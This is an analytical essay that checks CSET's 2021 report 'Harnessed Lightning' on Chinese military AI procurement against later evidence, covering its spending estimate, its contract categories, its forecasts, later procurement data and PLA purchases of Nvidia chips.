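# CSET's "Harnessed Lightning" (2021) on Chinese military AI, checked against later evidence

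## How the 2021 report counted Chinese military AI purchases

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, studies the artificial intelligence (AI) that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, bought over eight months of 2020. All three worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The report uses procurement notices, in which military units and state arms makers ask for goods and announce who will supply them. From 343 contracts, it describes what the PLA was buying, estimates that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and gives some expectations for the next five to ten years.

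Chinese planners divide PLA modernization into three phases. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, meant motor vehicles, armor and other modern platforms. Informatization, the main effort since the 1990s, means tying forces together with sensors, data links and precision weapons. Intelligentization, which entered China's defense white papers in 2015, adds AI and autonomous systems to the other two. The phases overlap considerably. In 2020 the PLA announced that it had "basically achieved" mechanization and set 2027 as the date for a fully mechanized and informatized force. Yet some units were still replacing towed artillery with self-propelled guns, according to the analyst Dean Cheng, whom "Harnessed Lightning" quotes.

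PLA officers write a great deal about intelligentized warfare, and most outside studies had relied on those writings, so they described what the PLA hoped to do. The PLA closely guards information about its actual equipment, but procurement records offered a way around that. They are also better evidence of priorities than published theory, because a unit that orders a drone swarm has to give up something else to buy it.

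### From 66,207 notices to 343 contracts

The dataset held 66,207 notices published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. About 29,000 were requirements, inquiries and bid solicitations, which come before a purchase and are evidence of what a buyer wants. CSET's later study *China's Military AI Wish List* uses the same kind of evidence, requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. Another 21,086 notices in the 2020 dataset were award notices, which name a purchase and usually a supplier. These are stronger evidence, but they don't prove that a unit has working equipment. Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote only that the PLA "ostensibly received" the goods. A further 2,845 notices modify or annul others.

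Of the 21,086 awards, the authors counted 18,354 as public. The rest were confidential or secret. The authors had titles for the classified notices, but only the public ones came with details such as the supplier, the end user and the price, so the analysis of AI purchases leaves the classified awards out. (The counts do not quite agree with each other. The authors' breakdown by type of notice adds up to 18,573 public awards, and they give the number of public notices of all kinds as 49,493, 49,913 and 45,868 in different places. Using the higher count of awards would lower the percentages below by a tenth of a point at most.)

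The report also counts purchases by state-owned defense companies as "PLA contracts". The five service branches of the time (the Ground Force, Navy, Air Force, Rocket Force and Strategic Support Force) awarded 3,726 of the public contracts. State-owned defense companies, theater commands, military academies and research institutes awarded the other 14,628. Much of the record therefore consists of arms makers buying parts, tools and software for themselves. The largest buyer of AI in the dataset was one of these companies, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, with 82 contracts across its subsidiaries.

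To find AI purchases, CSET searched contract titles for 14 keywords. Some were narrow ("artificial intelligence", "computer vision") and others very broad ("automatic", "prediction", "unmanned", "learning"). The search returned 523 contracts, many of them unrelated to AI. For example, "learning" brought in military education, and "robot" brought in factory machinery. After reading the titles and descriptions, CSET removed 180, leaving 343, or 1.9 percent of public awards. AI contracts made up 5.0 percent of the service branches' awards (188 of 3,726), and the share for all other buyers works out at about 1.1 percent.

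"Harnessed Lightning" deliberately uses a broad definition of AI. The US Defense Department defines AI as machines performing tasks that normally require human intelligence, which includes decades-old autopilots, and Chinese engineers often use the words for "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably. Fedasiuk and colleagues counted off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring, "intelligent" power distribution, and a contract for algorithms that use seismic imaging to estimate how deep a projectile penetrates. They excluded drone wing parts, molds for making drones, and "intelligent welding systems". If "AI" means machine learning, the true number is probably well under 343, although the title search will also have missed some purchases whose titles contained none of the 14 search words.

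The authors then sorted the contracts by hand into seven applications, from autonomous vehicles to target recognition, with an eighth label for the remainder. They checked their labels with Elicit, a research assistant that the lab Ought had built on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Elicit labeled each contract after being given the authors' labels for some of the others as examples. It agreed with the authors half the time. One of them reviewed the disagreements and changed some of the labels, and agreement rose to 62 percent on a second run. The authors kept their own labels where the two still differed. The writer of the newsletter ChinAI, in a passage reproduced in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat* (2021), found the first result funny but took the exercise as a sign of how hard the team had tried to double-check its work. The check is weak because Elicit was given the authors'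 own labels as examples, and some of the improvement may come from the authors changing their labels to match Elicit's. Having a second person label the contracts without seeing the first labels would have been a stronger check. This weakness mostly affects the breakdown by application, since the 1.9 percent depends on the manual review that removed the 180.

*Harnessed Lightning* does not claim to include every procurement notice from the period. The notices often have vague titles and give little detail about how a product works. Outsiders also have trouble confirming what they find. In October 2025, Reuters journalists who reviewed PLA procurement notices could not verify all the tenders at issue (Taipei Times, 2025). The most serious limit of these records is secrecy, because the programs that matter most in a war are the least likely to appear in a public notice.

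### The $1.6 billion estimate

China publishes no figure for military AI spending, so "Harnessed Lightning" estimates it from three numbers. The official defense budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with a published breakdown, equipment took 41 percent of the budget, and the same share in 2021 would be about $86 billion. AI made up 1.9 percent of public contract awards, and that share of $86 billion is about $1.6 billion. On its page for the report, CSET says the PLA "likely" spends more than this each year.

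The last step is the problem because it converts a share of notices into a share of money. The two are equal only if AI contracts cost about as much, on average, as other contracts. If a navy places 98 orders for ship parts at $10 million each and two orders for software at $250,000 each, software is 2 percent of its orders but about 0.05 percent of its spending.

The AI contracts in the dataset were small. Only 205 of the 343 listed a price, ranging from $1,300 for an alarm-detection system to $3 million for a platform for managing drone data. These 205 averaged about $240,000 and totaled $49 million. (An endnote gives the total as 3.5 billion yuan, or about $500 million, but 205 contracts averaging 1.6 or 1.7 million yuan come to roughly 330 to 350 million yuan. The yuan figure is therefore ten times too large, and the dollar figure is right.) If the 138 contracts without a price cost the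 same on average, and the other four months of the year were like these eight, the total would be around $120 million a year, about a thirteenth of $1.6 billion. For these contracts to total $1.6 billion a year, the average one would have to cost about $3.1 million, slightly more than the most expensive one on the list.

Everything else must then lie outside the public awards. Fedasiuk and colleagues thought much of it does, because AI was still an emerging technology, so more of the money would go to research than to finished products, and because the costliest projects were probably classified. They called the contracts "noticeably small" and supposed that the data lacked the PLA's equivalent of a major American acquisition program. Both reasons are plausible, and both imply a higher true figure. But an estimate is a floor only if every serious error makes it too low, and the small size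 of the AI contracts may well make this one too high. How much too high depends on the average price of the other 18,011 public awards, which range from toilet seats and ball bearings to finished combat drones. If warships and aircraft dominate the $86 billion, AI's share of the money could be far below its share of the notices.

The estimate also depends on the choice of denominator. "Harnessed Lightning" applies the 1.9 percent share to the PLA's budget, but four-fifths of the notices behind that figure come from bodies other than the service branches, many of them companies. Using the 5.0 percent share for the service branches instead gives about $4.3 billion. Neither choice is clearly better, and switching between them nearly triples the estimate, so the result is quite uncertain. The report's looser phrase, "low billions", is about as precise as the method allows, and a figure in the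 hundreds of millions is hard to rule out for purchases alone. CSET put the raw award data on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so readers can test other assumptions.

### The comparison with the United States

*Harnessed Lightning* took its upper figure of $2.7 billion from an earlier CSET paper, *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019). Acharya and Arnold began with $44.8 billion of Chinese government science spending in 2018 that the finance ministry had not assigned to any line item. They supposed that all of it might be military, counted about 60 percent as research and development, and guessed that between 1 and 10 percent of that went to AI. They rated the resulting range of $0.3 billion to $2.7 billion "very low certainty" and asked readers not to cite the component figures on their own. In the PLA range of $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, the lower figure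 is an estimate of equipment spending, while the upper figure is the top of a guess about research spending two years earlier. Because these are different quantities, the upper figure does not set a limit on equipment spending.

Fedasiuk and colleagues compared this range with US military spending in 2020, which they put at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. They concluded that Chinese spending was "likely on par". But the Chinese count also includes autonomous systems, since "unmanned" was one of the keywords and vehicles were the largest category. They acknowledge this mismatch in an endnote. The comparable US total is the sum of both parts, $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which overlaps with the Chinese range only between $2.5 billion and $2.7 billion.

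Even the low end of the American range is doubtful as a figure for 2020. It appears to come from *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a CSET paper that Fedasiuk co-wrote. That paper gives $0.8 billion and $1.7 billion as the Pentagon's requests for fiscal 2021, and has higher numbers for fiscal 2020. The high end seems to come from *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is* (Peltier, 2020), for which Peltier trained a machine-learning model to sort more than 10,000 Pentagon research programs by technology.

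| Source and year | AI ($ billion) | Autonomy ($ billion) | Together ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Fedasiuk and colleagues, per year | not separated | not separated | 1.6–2.7 |
| US: Konaev and colleagues, fiscal 2020 | 0.93 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| US: Konaev and colleagues, fiscal 2021 request | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| US: Peltier, fiscal 2020, research only | 1.36 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| US: Peltier, fiscal 2021 request, research only | 1.98 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

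For 2020, both American sources point to between $4.6 billion and $4.9 billion, or roughly 1.7 to 3 times the Chinese range. But Peltier warned that the model was picking up false positives, since the Pentagon reported only $841 million for AI in its 2021 request, though that count leaves out purchases. Konaev and colleagues also ran a keyword search, about as broad as the Chinese one, over the Pentagon's basic, applied and advanced research. The lowest-level budget items they found add up to about $5.2 billion a year for autonomy between fiscal 2018 and 2020, excluding purchases of finished systems. They thought that totals at this level were probably too low.

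Based on the figures in "Harnessed Lightning", the United States was probably spending more than China on military AI. Prices are lower in China, so a dollar buys more there, which "Harnessed Lightning" mentions but does not adjust for. Classified Chinese programs could also be large. Outsiders therefore don't know the Chinese total, but neither point shows that China matched American spending.

The claim that Chinese and US military spending on AI were about equal nonetheless spread. CSET's executive summary called PLA investment "roughly equivalent to that of the U.S. military", but left out the breakdown that would let a reader see the problem. A month later Fedasiuk (2021), in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept*, repeated that both countries were investing "about the same amount", in the low billions. A magazine item was headlined *China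 Matching Pentagon Spending on AI*. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research* went further and said PLA spending might be higher, which follows only if Chinese spending on AI and autonomy is compared with American spending on AI alone. The article did print both American ranges. It also reversed one finding, reporting that just 22 of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were free of US restrictions, when 22 was the number that faced them. CSET linked to the story and wrote that China "could be investing more".

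Some of the coverage also challenged an older, much larger estimate. In 2018 a US Air Force general, VeraLinn Jamieson, had estimated that China's total spending on AI would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, and commentators had since treated the number as government research money. In The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat*, the journalist Dina Temple-Raston pointed out that even $2.7 billion was far below that, and that no one had ever substantiated the larger figure. The CSET estimates are more reliable on this point, since errors of the size discussed above would not bring them near $70 billion. The trade publication Naval Technology also reported the narrower claim about the United States, giving the $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion range as the PLA's yearly spending on AI "research and procurement" and calling it approximately equal to the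 American figure.

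## What the report found in the 2020 contracts and what it expected

The 343 contracts show what the PLA was buying more reliably than how much it was spending. Fedasiuk and colleagues found that more than a third were for vehicles, mostly aircraft. Nearly a fifth were for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which includes software for analyzing satellite images and foreign documents. Software for commanding troops and software for recognizing targets each made up about 4 percent.

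| Application | Contracts | Share | One of the contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | "Drone swarm targets" for the Ground Force, $900,000 |
| ISR | 63 | 18% | Multilingual text processing for the Strategic Support Force |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | An "intelligent packaging system" for bullets, $275,000 |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | Software that groups online opinion by theme, for a military university |
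| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A drone simulation and training center, $630,000 |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | Decision software for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Deep-learning software for detecting targets at sea |
| Other (by subtraction) | 41 | 12% | Tests of an accelerator card on a Chinese processor |

The groups are rough. Suppliers and buyers called nearly all the vehicles "intelligent", but the authors could seldom tell whether machine learning was involved, or whether an aircraft flew itself or had a pilot on the ground. The vehicle group also includes at least four satellite contracts and the study of how deep a projectile penetrates, which the authors labeled "Autonomous Vehicles (Munitions)". Outsiders can't easily check the counts, because CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, released on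 GitHub, gives the title, buyer and other details of each contract but not the application label. To check the figure of 121, they would have to sort all 343 contracts again.

The swarm order shows how little a notice may reveal. The main text of "Harnessed Lightning" describes a $900,000 order from October 2020 to build "drone swarm targets". An appendix lists the Ground Force's most expensive AI contract, worth $890,000, to develop a drone swarm. These are almost certainly the same order, but the first description suggests targets for air defense crews to practice on, while the second could mean a swarm built to attack. The authors said they could not tell from the contract what an engagement with the swarm would look like.

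For many other contracts, the detail comes from the supplier's advertising. In November 2020 the Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space, cyber and information warfare, ordered a "multilingual intelligent text processing system" from a company called Glaucus-Tech. "Harnessed Lightning" cites the company's website, which advertised a speech recognition product that supposedly translated foreign languages into Chinese with 80 percent accuracy. The report also found that the company's products ran on processors from the American firm Nvidia. The advertisement makes it plausible that the PLA wanted help reading foreign material, but the product on the website may not be the one the force bought.

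The Ground Force also hired 4Paradigm, one of China's largest sellers of AI software to businesses, to supply a "battalion and company command decision-making model and human-machine teaming software". Battalions and companies are small formations, so this was a tool for junior commanders. When Fedasiuk and colleagues could find enough detail about a command project, its software seemed to support human decisions rather than replace them. Companies outside their dataset advertised more ambitious products. StarSee, for example, offered a system to identify foreign weapons in video and estimate the threat from each. Such companies named the military as a customer or partner, but Fedasiuk and colleagues could not confirm from procurement records that the PLA had bought each product.

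### Where the conclusions go beyond the counts

In their conclusion, Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that "a plurality" of the PLA's equipment contracts concerned information operations and dominance of the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that radio and radar use. But they counted only 29 such contracts out of 343, which makes this the fourth-largest group. Adding all 63 intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance contracts would bring it to 92, still well short of the 121 for vehicles. The claim could refer to all 18,354 public awards, but the researchers never sorted those by application, and jamming is unlikely to be the largest category among general military supplies. The claim looks like a mistake. The next sentence in the report is the forecast about undersea warfare and jamming, so readers may take the claim as support for it. The executive summary fits the counts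 better, since the apparent PLA priorities it names (intelligence analysis, maintenance, information warfare and vehicles) are the four largest groups.

Even the 29 contracts are weak evidence of a plan to jam American systems. Some are for cybersecurity or for monitoring public opinion. "Harnessed Lightning" lists seven electronic warfare contracts with identifiable buyers, and only one of the seven titles mentions jamming. The others include a terminal for collecting environmental noise at a space launch center and switches that protect optical fiber lines. The jamming contract, from a munitions test range, is for research on "key test technology" for a microwave reconnaissance and jamming drone. The appendix describes what appears to be the same purchase as a $160,000 contract to develop the drone itself. A Ground Force order for "electromagnetic weapon" payloads on small drones fits the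 forecast better. The Navy's submarine academy bought signal processing that cancels interference, which would protect Chinese sensors rather than blind American ones.

Most of the case for this expectation comes from the writings of PLA officers and engineers. They describe "systems destruction" warfare, in which a force wins by breaking the networks that connect the enemy's sensors, commanders and weapons, without having to destroy the enemy's forces one by one. "Harnessed Lightning" quotes a 2011 textbook on the American military's dependence on battlefield networks, written before most of the recent progress in AI. Fedasiuk's opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2021) mentions more recent ideas, such as radar jamming that adapts to its target and "vulnerability fuzzing" (feeding a program faulty inputs until it fails). These sources are good evidence that the PLA wanted to attack American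 networks, but much weaker evidence that AI had made it any better at doing so.

The contracts give even less support to what the report expected undersea. Five contracts, or 1.5 percent of the AI total, were for autonomous underwater vehicles. The vehicles were mostly small or medium-sized and meant for surveillance. The Strategic Support Force ordered some of them from Tianhe Defense. The Navy also ordered ocean mapping, and several buyers hired Harbin Engineering University to work on recognizing targets underwater.

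Fedasiuk and colleagues therefore relied on other evidence, including two tests of underwater vehicles in 2020 and a 2021 research paper that lists nearly a dozen Chinese models. In June 2020, Haidou 1 dived below 10,000 meters in the Mariana Trench. In November, Sea-Whale 2000 finished a 37-day test, covering 1,250 miles in the South China Sea. Both vehicles came from the Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The tests demonstrated depth and endurance, which are useful to a navy, but neither involved finding a submarine.

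Two months before the report, Fedasiuk had set out the undersea evidence at greater length in CSET's *Leviathan Wakes*. The article is more cautious. Fedasiuk wrote that the Chinese fleet still consisted mainly of experiments and prototypes. Most models could not run for more than 24 hours without recharging or refueling, and their software could not reliably detect undersea targets. Gliders, which are slow vehicles that use very little power, had better range, and Indonesian fishermen had been pulling them up since 2018. But a glider has to surface to send its data, which makes it easier to find. The large vehicles HSU-001 and Haishen 6000 had no visible weapons. (The two publications also disagree about when the PLA commissioned its "Underwater Great Wall", a network of listening devices on the seabed. The article has 2013 and the report 2017.)

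But research was growing quickly. In 2015, only 15 major Chinese universities had undersea vehicle research teams. In 2019, more than 40 universities had 159 projects. On this evidence alone, it was reasonable to expect China to build many more vehicles. Fedasiuk and colleagues left open whether those vehicles would reduce the American advantage. That is harder to predict because it depends on batteries, sensors and communication through seawater as well as on AI.

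Secrecy is a fair defense of "Harnessed Lightning", since a low count of public contracts doesn't mean low spending on undersea or electronic warfare. But if the important contracts are secret, the forecasts have to be based on doctrine, research papers and tests, most of which analysts could have used without the procurement data.

### Three tensions in the PLA's plans

Fedasiuk and colleagues also described three problems that they thought would define the PLA's use of AI in the 2020s and beyond. One is that the PLA is building the kind of network it plans to attack. Its planners admire the American "combat cloud", in which aircraft, ships and ground units share data so that any of them can find a target for another, but they also consider it easy to jam or hack. A Chinese copy would have similar weaknesses, and Fedasiuk and colleagues could not see how the PLA planned to protect it. They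 suggested that the PLA might run AI on the vehicle or satellite itself, known as edge AI. A drone with its own target recognition software, for example, can keep working after it loses contact with headquarters. The PLA would have to trust the software more, since nobody could correct it during the mission.

Another problem was the PLA's dependence in 2021 on AI chips designed by American companies and made in Taiwan and South Korea. Researchers at China's industry ministry had estimated that the country relied on imports for more than 90 percent of its high-end chips. Chinese military buyers got American processors through intermediaries, and few of their suppliers were under US restrictions. In *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying*, a magazine article from November 2021, Fedasiuk mentions a supplier to the Strategic Support Force that had bought the web address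 "nvidiagpu.com". Tighter controls could hurt the PLA but could also push China to build its own chip industry, and Fedasiuk and colleagues warned against cutting off the supply lightly.

The third problem is a disagreement within the PLA over lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. China's government has called for a ban on them but defines them extremely narrowly. In 2021 three PLA researchers discussed reports that a Turkish drone had attacked a person in Libya without instructions, and warned that such weapons lacked moral responsibility and challenged humanitarian law. Other officers and engineers expect combat to become too fast for unaided humans, which is an argument for letting machines decide more.

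Chinese laboratories were also working on target recognition, which such weapons need. In recent papers, PLA and defense industry engineers reported software that recognized targets with more than 80 percent accuracy, though many of the programs had been trained only on overhead images of stationary objects. Target recognition does not make a weapon autonomous if a person must still approve each attack, but it removes one of the main technical obstacles, so whether to require that approval becomes more a matter of policy.

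### Six expectations

Fedasiuk and colleagues gave their main forecasts a horizon of "five to 10 years". Counted from October 2021, that period ends somewhere between October 2026 and October 2031. They gave no probabilities and did not define "likely" or "may". Their expectations are scattered through the report, and some are firmer in one place than in another. Collected and put in a form that later evidence can test, they are:

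1. The PLA will keep investing in AI to erode the American advantage in undersea warfare. The authors wrote that it "will likely continue investing" over the next five to ten years. This is a forecast about effort, so success or failure at sea has no bearing on it.
2. The PLA Navy will have more autonomous surface and undersea vehicles and will use them to limit the US Navy's access to the waters between the first and second island chains. (The first chain runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and the second runs through Guam.) The wording is "will likely continue expanding", with the same horizon. Evidence about the number of vehicles, and about where they operate, would test it.
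3. The PLA will use AI to jam and blind American military networks. In the executive summary, it will "likely" keep investing in AI to disrupt them within five to ten years. In the conclusion, it "will seek opportunities to jam, blind, and hack" them, without a "likely" and without any mention of AI in that clause.
4. The PLA will run AI on the platform itself to make up for weaknesses in its own networks. The authors wrote only that it "may adopt" such applications, and gave no date.
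5. Restrictions on chips will slow the PLA's adoption of AI. In the body of the report, they "would likely slow or impair" it if they caused a significant shortage and China still struggled to make its own chips. In the executive summary, controls "may hinder" the usefulness and availability of AI systems. Neither version has a date.
6. The PLA will develop weapons that can find and attack people autonomously. The wording is "may yet develop", again with no date.

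Several of these expectations could hardly have turned out wrong. The PLA was already investing in undersea AI and in ways to disrupt American networks in 2021, so expectations 1 and 3 would be wrong only if it stopped, which was very unlikely during a growing military rivalry. Expectations worded with "may" are compatible with any outcome. For example, expectation 6 would be supported if the PLA fielded an autonomous weapon, but it would not be disproved if the PLA fielded none by 2031. Expectation 4 had partly come true before publication, since Fedasiuk and colleagues had found maintenance software for satellites and target recognition for underwater vehicles among the 2020 contracts.

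The expectations about vehicles and chips are more useful tests. The vehicle forecast could have failed if the PLA Navy had found that small underwater vehicles were not worth the money, or had kept them close to shore. The chip forecast could fail if the PLA lost access to advanced foreign chips and kept adopting AI at the same pace. Confirming that forecast is harder, because a slowdown might have other causes, such as corruption or poor data, and nobody can observe how fast the PLA would have adopted AI with all the chips it wanted.

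Command and control is missing from the list because Fedasiuk and colleagues made no forecast about it. They reported that the public data did "not indicate that it is a priority", but warned that the most significant projects were probably classified. If the PLA later buys a lot of command software, its priorities may have changed since 2020, or its earlier work may not have appeared in the public notices.

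Fedasiuk was less careful about this in the magazine article. He used the low counts for command software and automated targeting to support the claim that China "doesn't appear focused on lethal autonomous weapons or automated nuclear launch". He explicitly limited the claim to public contracts but left out the warning about classified projects. A military is very unlikely to put software for launching nuclear weapons out to public tender, so its absence from these 343 contracts is almost no evidence that China isn't working on it.

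## Contract volume, suppliers and chips from 2022 to 2026

The best evidence on what the PLA bought after 2020 is a second CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), which analyzed 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. Of these, 2,090 listed a price, totaling $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. The average in 2020 was $240,000, so the typical public AI contract was still small. If the contracts without a listed price cost the same on average, the total is between $370 million and $440 million a year, depending on how many records are missing from early 2023. That is far below the $1.6 billion a year estimated in "Harnessed Lightning".

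McFaul and colleagues used the same two kinds of notice as the 2021 report, competitive awards and sole-source purchases. They searched these notices for hundreds of Chinese terms, from "neural network" to "swarm", and classified each result in two ways. They sorted the notices by title using a longer list of words, and they used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI language model, to compare each notice with a written definition of AI-related purchases. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. The model also extracted the price, the winner and the other bidders, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand.

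This procedure is more systematic than the one from 2021, but nobody reviewed the cases in which the word list and the model made the same mistake. That matters because the title list includes "data", "server", "experiment" and "analysis". The definition is also so broad that an order for ordinary servers could qualify. It covers anything that "may involve" AI systems, hardware that "may incorporate or enable" them, and the collection, processing or labeling of data.

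### How much the count grew

McFaul and colleagues found 1,249 AI-related notices between May and December 2024, about 3.6 times the 343 contracts from eight months of 2020. The total value rose by about the same factor, from $49 million to $183.2 million. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, since 73 percent of the later contracts listed a price, compared with 60 percent of the 2020 contracts.

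The factor of 3.6 isn't a reliable growth rate. There were 1,039 notices from May to December 2023, so the count rose by 20 percent over the following year. (McFaul and colleagues give 16 percent, perhaps because they divided the increase by the 2024 figure.) Going from 343 contracts in 2020 to 1,039 in 2023 would have required growth of about 45 percent a year. That jump falls exactly where one study ends and the other begins, so a good part of it probably comes from the wider definition and the longer list of search terms, though purchases may really have grown that fast and then slowed.

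The mix of buyers may also have changed. State-owned enterprises placed at least 98 of the 343 orders in 2020, so the PLA itself placed at most 245. The later dataset also includes purchases by state-owned enterprises, but McFaul and colleagues say only that the PLA was the buyer "in most cases". If that means between half and nearly all of the notices, the PLA's own purchases grew by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

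The new study also cannot be used to update the finding that AI made up 1.9 percent of public awards, because McFaul and colleagues give only the number of AI-related awards in 2023 and 2024, not the total. If the PLA published three or four times as many notices of every kind, AI's share may not have changed.

The 20 percent increase is more trustworthy because both years went through the same procedure and the May to December comparison avoids the gap in the data from January to April 2023. Contract values are less steady. The other months contain a fifth of the notices but more than a third of the money, so a few large contracts can change the totals considerably.

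A reorganization of the PLA also complicates comparisons with 2020. In April 2024 the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had placed 65 of the 188 AI orders from the service branches in 2020, more than any other service. Its space and cyber units became the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, and a new Information Support Force took charge of military networks. This shouldn't affect the overall count, which covers the whole PLA, but a comparison between services has to add the successors together. Sources can also use the new names for older contracts. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* attributes a contract from late 2022 to a Cyberspace Force unit, more than a year before the reorganization.

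The effect of the corruption investigations is harder to estimate. In July 2023, the PLA's Equipment Development Department asked for reports of corruption in procurement going back to October 2017. In October 2023, China removed its defense minister, Li Shangfu, who had run the department until 2022. The 2020 contracts fall within the period under investigation, so bribes or favoritism may have influenced who won some of them and at what price. Once the investigations began, nervous officials may have put off purchases, which would lower the later counts of notices, or advertised more purchases openly, which would raise the counts. We can't tell from the number of notices which effect was larger.

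### Who supplied the AI

In 2020, 331 of the contracts named a supplier. There were 273 different suppliers, and none won more than four contracts. Fedasiuk and colleagues classified 166 of the suppliers, or 61 percent, as private companies. Two-thirds of these companies were founded in 2010 or later, and most had fewer than 50 employees. The text of "Harnessed Lightning" says that private companies won 61 percent of the contracts, but 166 out of 273 is a share of suppliers, as the report's own chart shows.

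McFaul and colleagues looked closely only at organizations that had won at least two contracts. When a company's website named a parent organization, they credited the company's contracts to the parent. This reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. They divided these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership.

| Repeat winners, 2023–2024 | Organizations | Contracts | Total of listed prices | Average price |
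|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned enterprises | 40 (by subtraction) | about 410 (estimated from prices) | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that most suppliers were small private companies, not the old state arms makers. McFaul and colleagues wrote that the old arms makers and their research partners still led, with 11 of the top 15 places. Both are right, because the first statement is about the number of suppliers and the second is about how much each of them won. In the later study, nontraditional vendors were 72 percent of the repeat winners but took only about a quarter of the money, while state-owned enterprises were 12 percent and took 63 percent.

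Some of the contrast also comes from how the studies counted suppliers. The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned maker of radar and other electronics, had four contracts in the 2020 list of top suppliers and 90 in the later one. Fedasiuk and colleagues apparently counted many subsidiaries separately, since about 67 of their 273 suppliers were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises. Grouping subsidiaries under a parent turns many small state suppliers into a few large ones, which makes state companies look more dominant in a ranking but also makes private companies a larger share of the list. The rise in the private share from 61 to 72 percent is therefore poor evidence that private companies' role grew.

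The label "nontraditional" is also generous. The most successful such vendor, with 20 contracts, was iFlytek Digital, which works on speech recognition and translation. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large AI company under US restrictions since 2019, until iFlytek sold its shares in 2021 to a group that included its own executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of these vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state. But they did not classify the 1,222 organizations that won only one contract each, which together account for more than 40 percent of all contracts. If most of these organizations are small private firms, the table understates the private share.

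State-owned enterprises had the larger contracts partly because China used to let only them compete for most major weapons. Private companies have mostly sold software, components, training systems and small drones. One exception is the TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone made by Sichuan Tengden, a nontraditional vendor. The PLA Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. According to McFaul and colleagues, the sale is one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state sector supplied the PLA with a complete military system. But Tengden's founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and had helped design two fighter jets, and the company received large investments from two regional governments. The sale shows that state companies no longer have a complete monopoly on whole weapons, but it is much weaker evidence of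 an arms industry independent of the state.

McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders, almost the same rate as state-owned enterprises (63 percent). They took this as a sign of real competition. However, each notice names at most three bidders, so a small company that came fourth is not counted. This inflates the success rates of all groups, probably most for those that lose most often.

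### American chips after the 2022 controls

In 2021, US restrictions mostly applied to named organizations, and only 8 percent of the PLA's AI suppliers faced them. For *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 follow-up, CSET researchers went back to the 2020 records and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. They found no orders for high-end chips from Huawei or other Chinese designers. The researchers doubted that restrictions on particular buyers could work, and proposed rules based on chip performance.

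The United States introduced such rules in October 2022, barring Nvidia from selling its A100 and better chips to anyone in China without a license, so the 8 percent figure was no longer a good measure of how exposed the PLA's suppliers were. Nvidia then sold China the A800, a version that stayed within the limits, until the United States banned it too in October 2023. In January 2026 the Trump administration began to allow some exports of the more powerful H200, though generally not to blacklisted organizations.

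PLA units kept asking for American chips throughout the period. For *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese business data company WireScreen analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70 and the newer H100 in 58. The National University of Defense Technology awarded the largest contract, worth about $55 million, to the distributor Digital China for a computing cluster. That is more than the total for all AI contracts with listed prices in the 2020 dataset.

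John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen study, told The New York Times that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA. "Irrefutably" is too strong, because the Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that the records do not document final delivery. In a 2025 Reuters investigation carried by TechCentral, reporters also could not tell whether the American chips in PLA documents had entered China before the controls.

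Northwestern Polytechnical University has been on a US blacklist since 2001. It appears in both CSET datasets as a supplier of AI to the PLA, with 33 contracts in 2023 and 2024. In October 2026 it bought two H200 chips from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan (about $130,000), according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The chips were for its management school, so the purchase is evidence that a blacklisted university could still buy them, but not that they were used in a weapon.

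The university's cybersecurity school had instead signed two rental contracts in January 2026, each for seven months' use of a server with eight H200 chips. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly what the university later paid for a single chip. Renting is difficult to stop at the border because nothing is shipped to the military user. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force similarly signed a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on a commercial company's processors.

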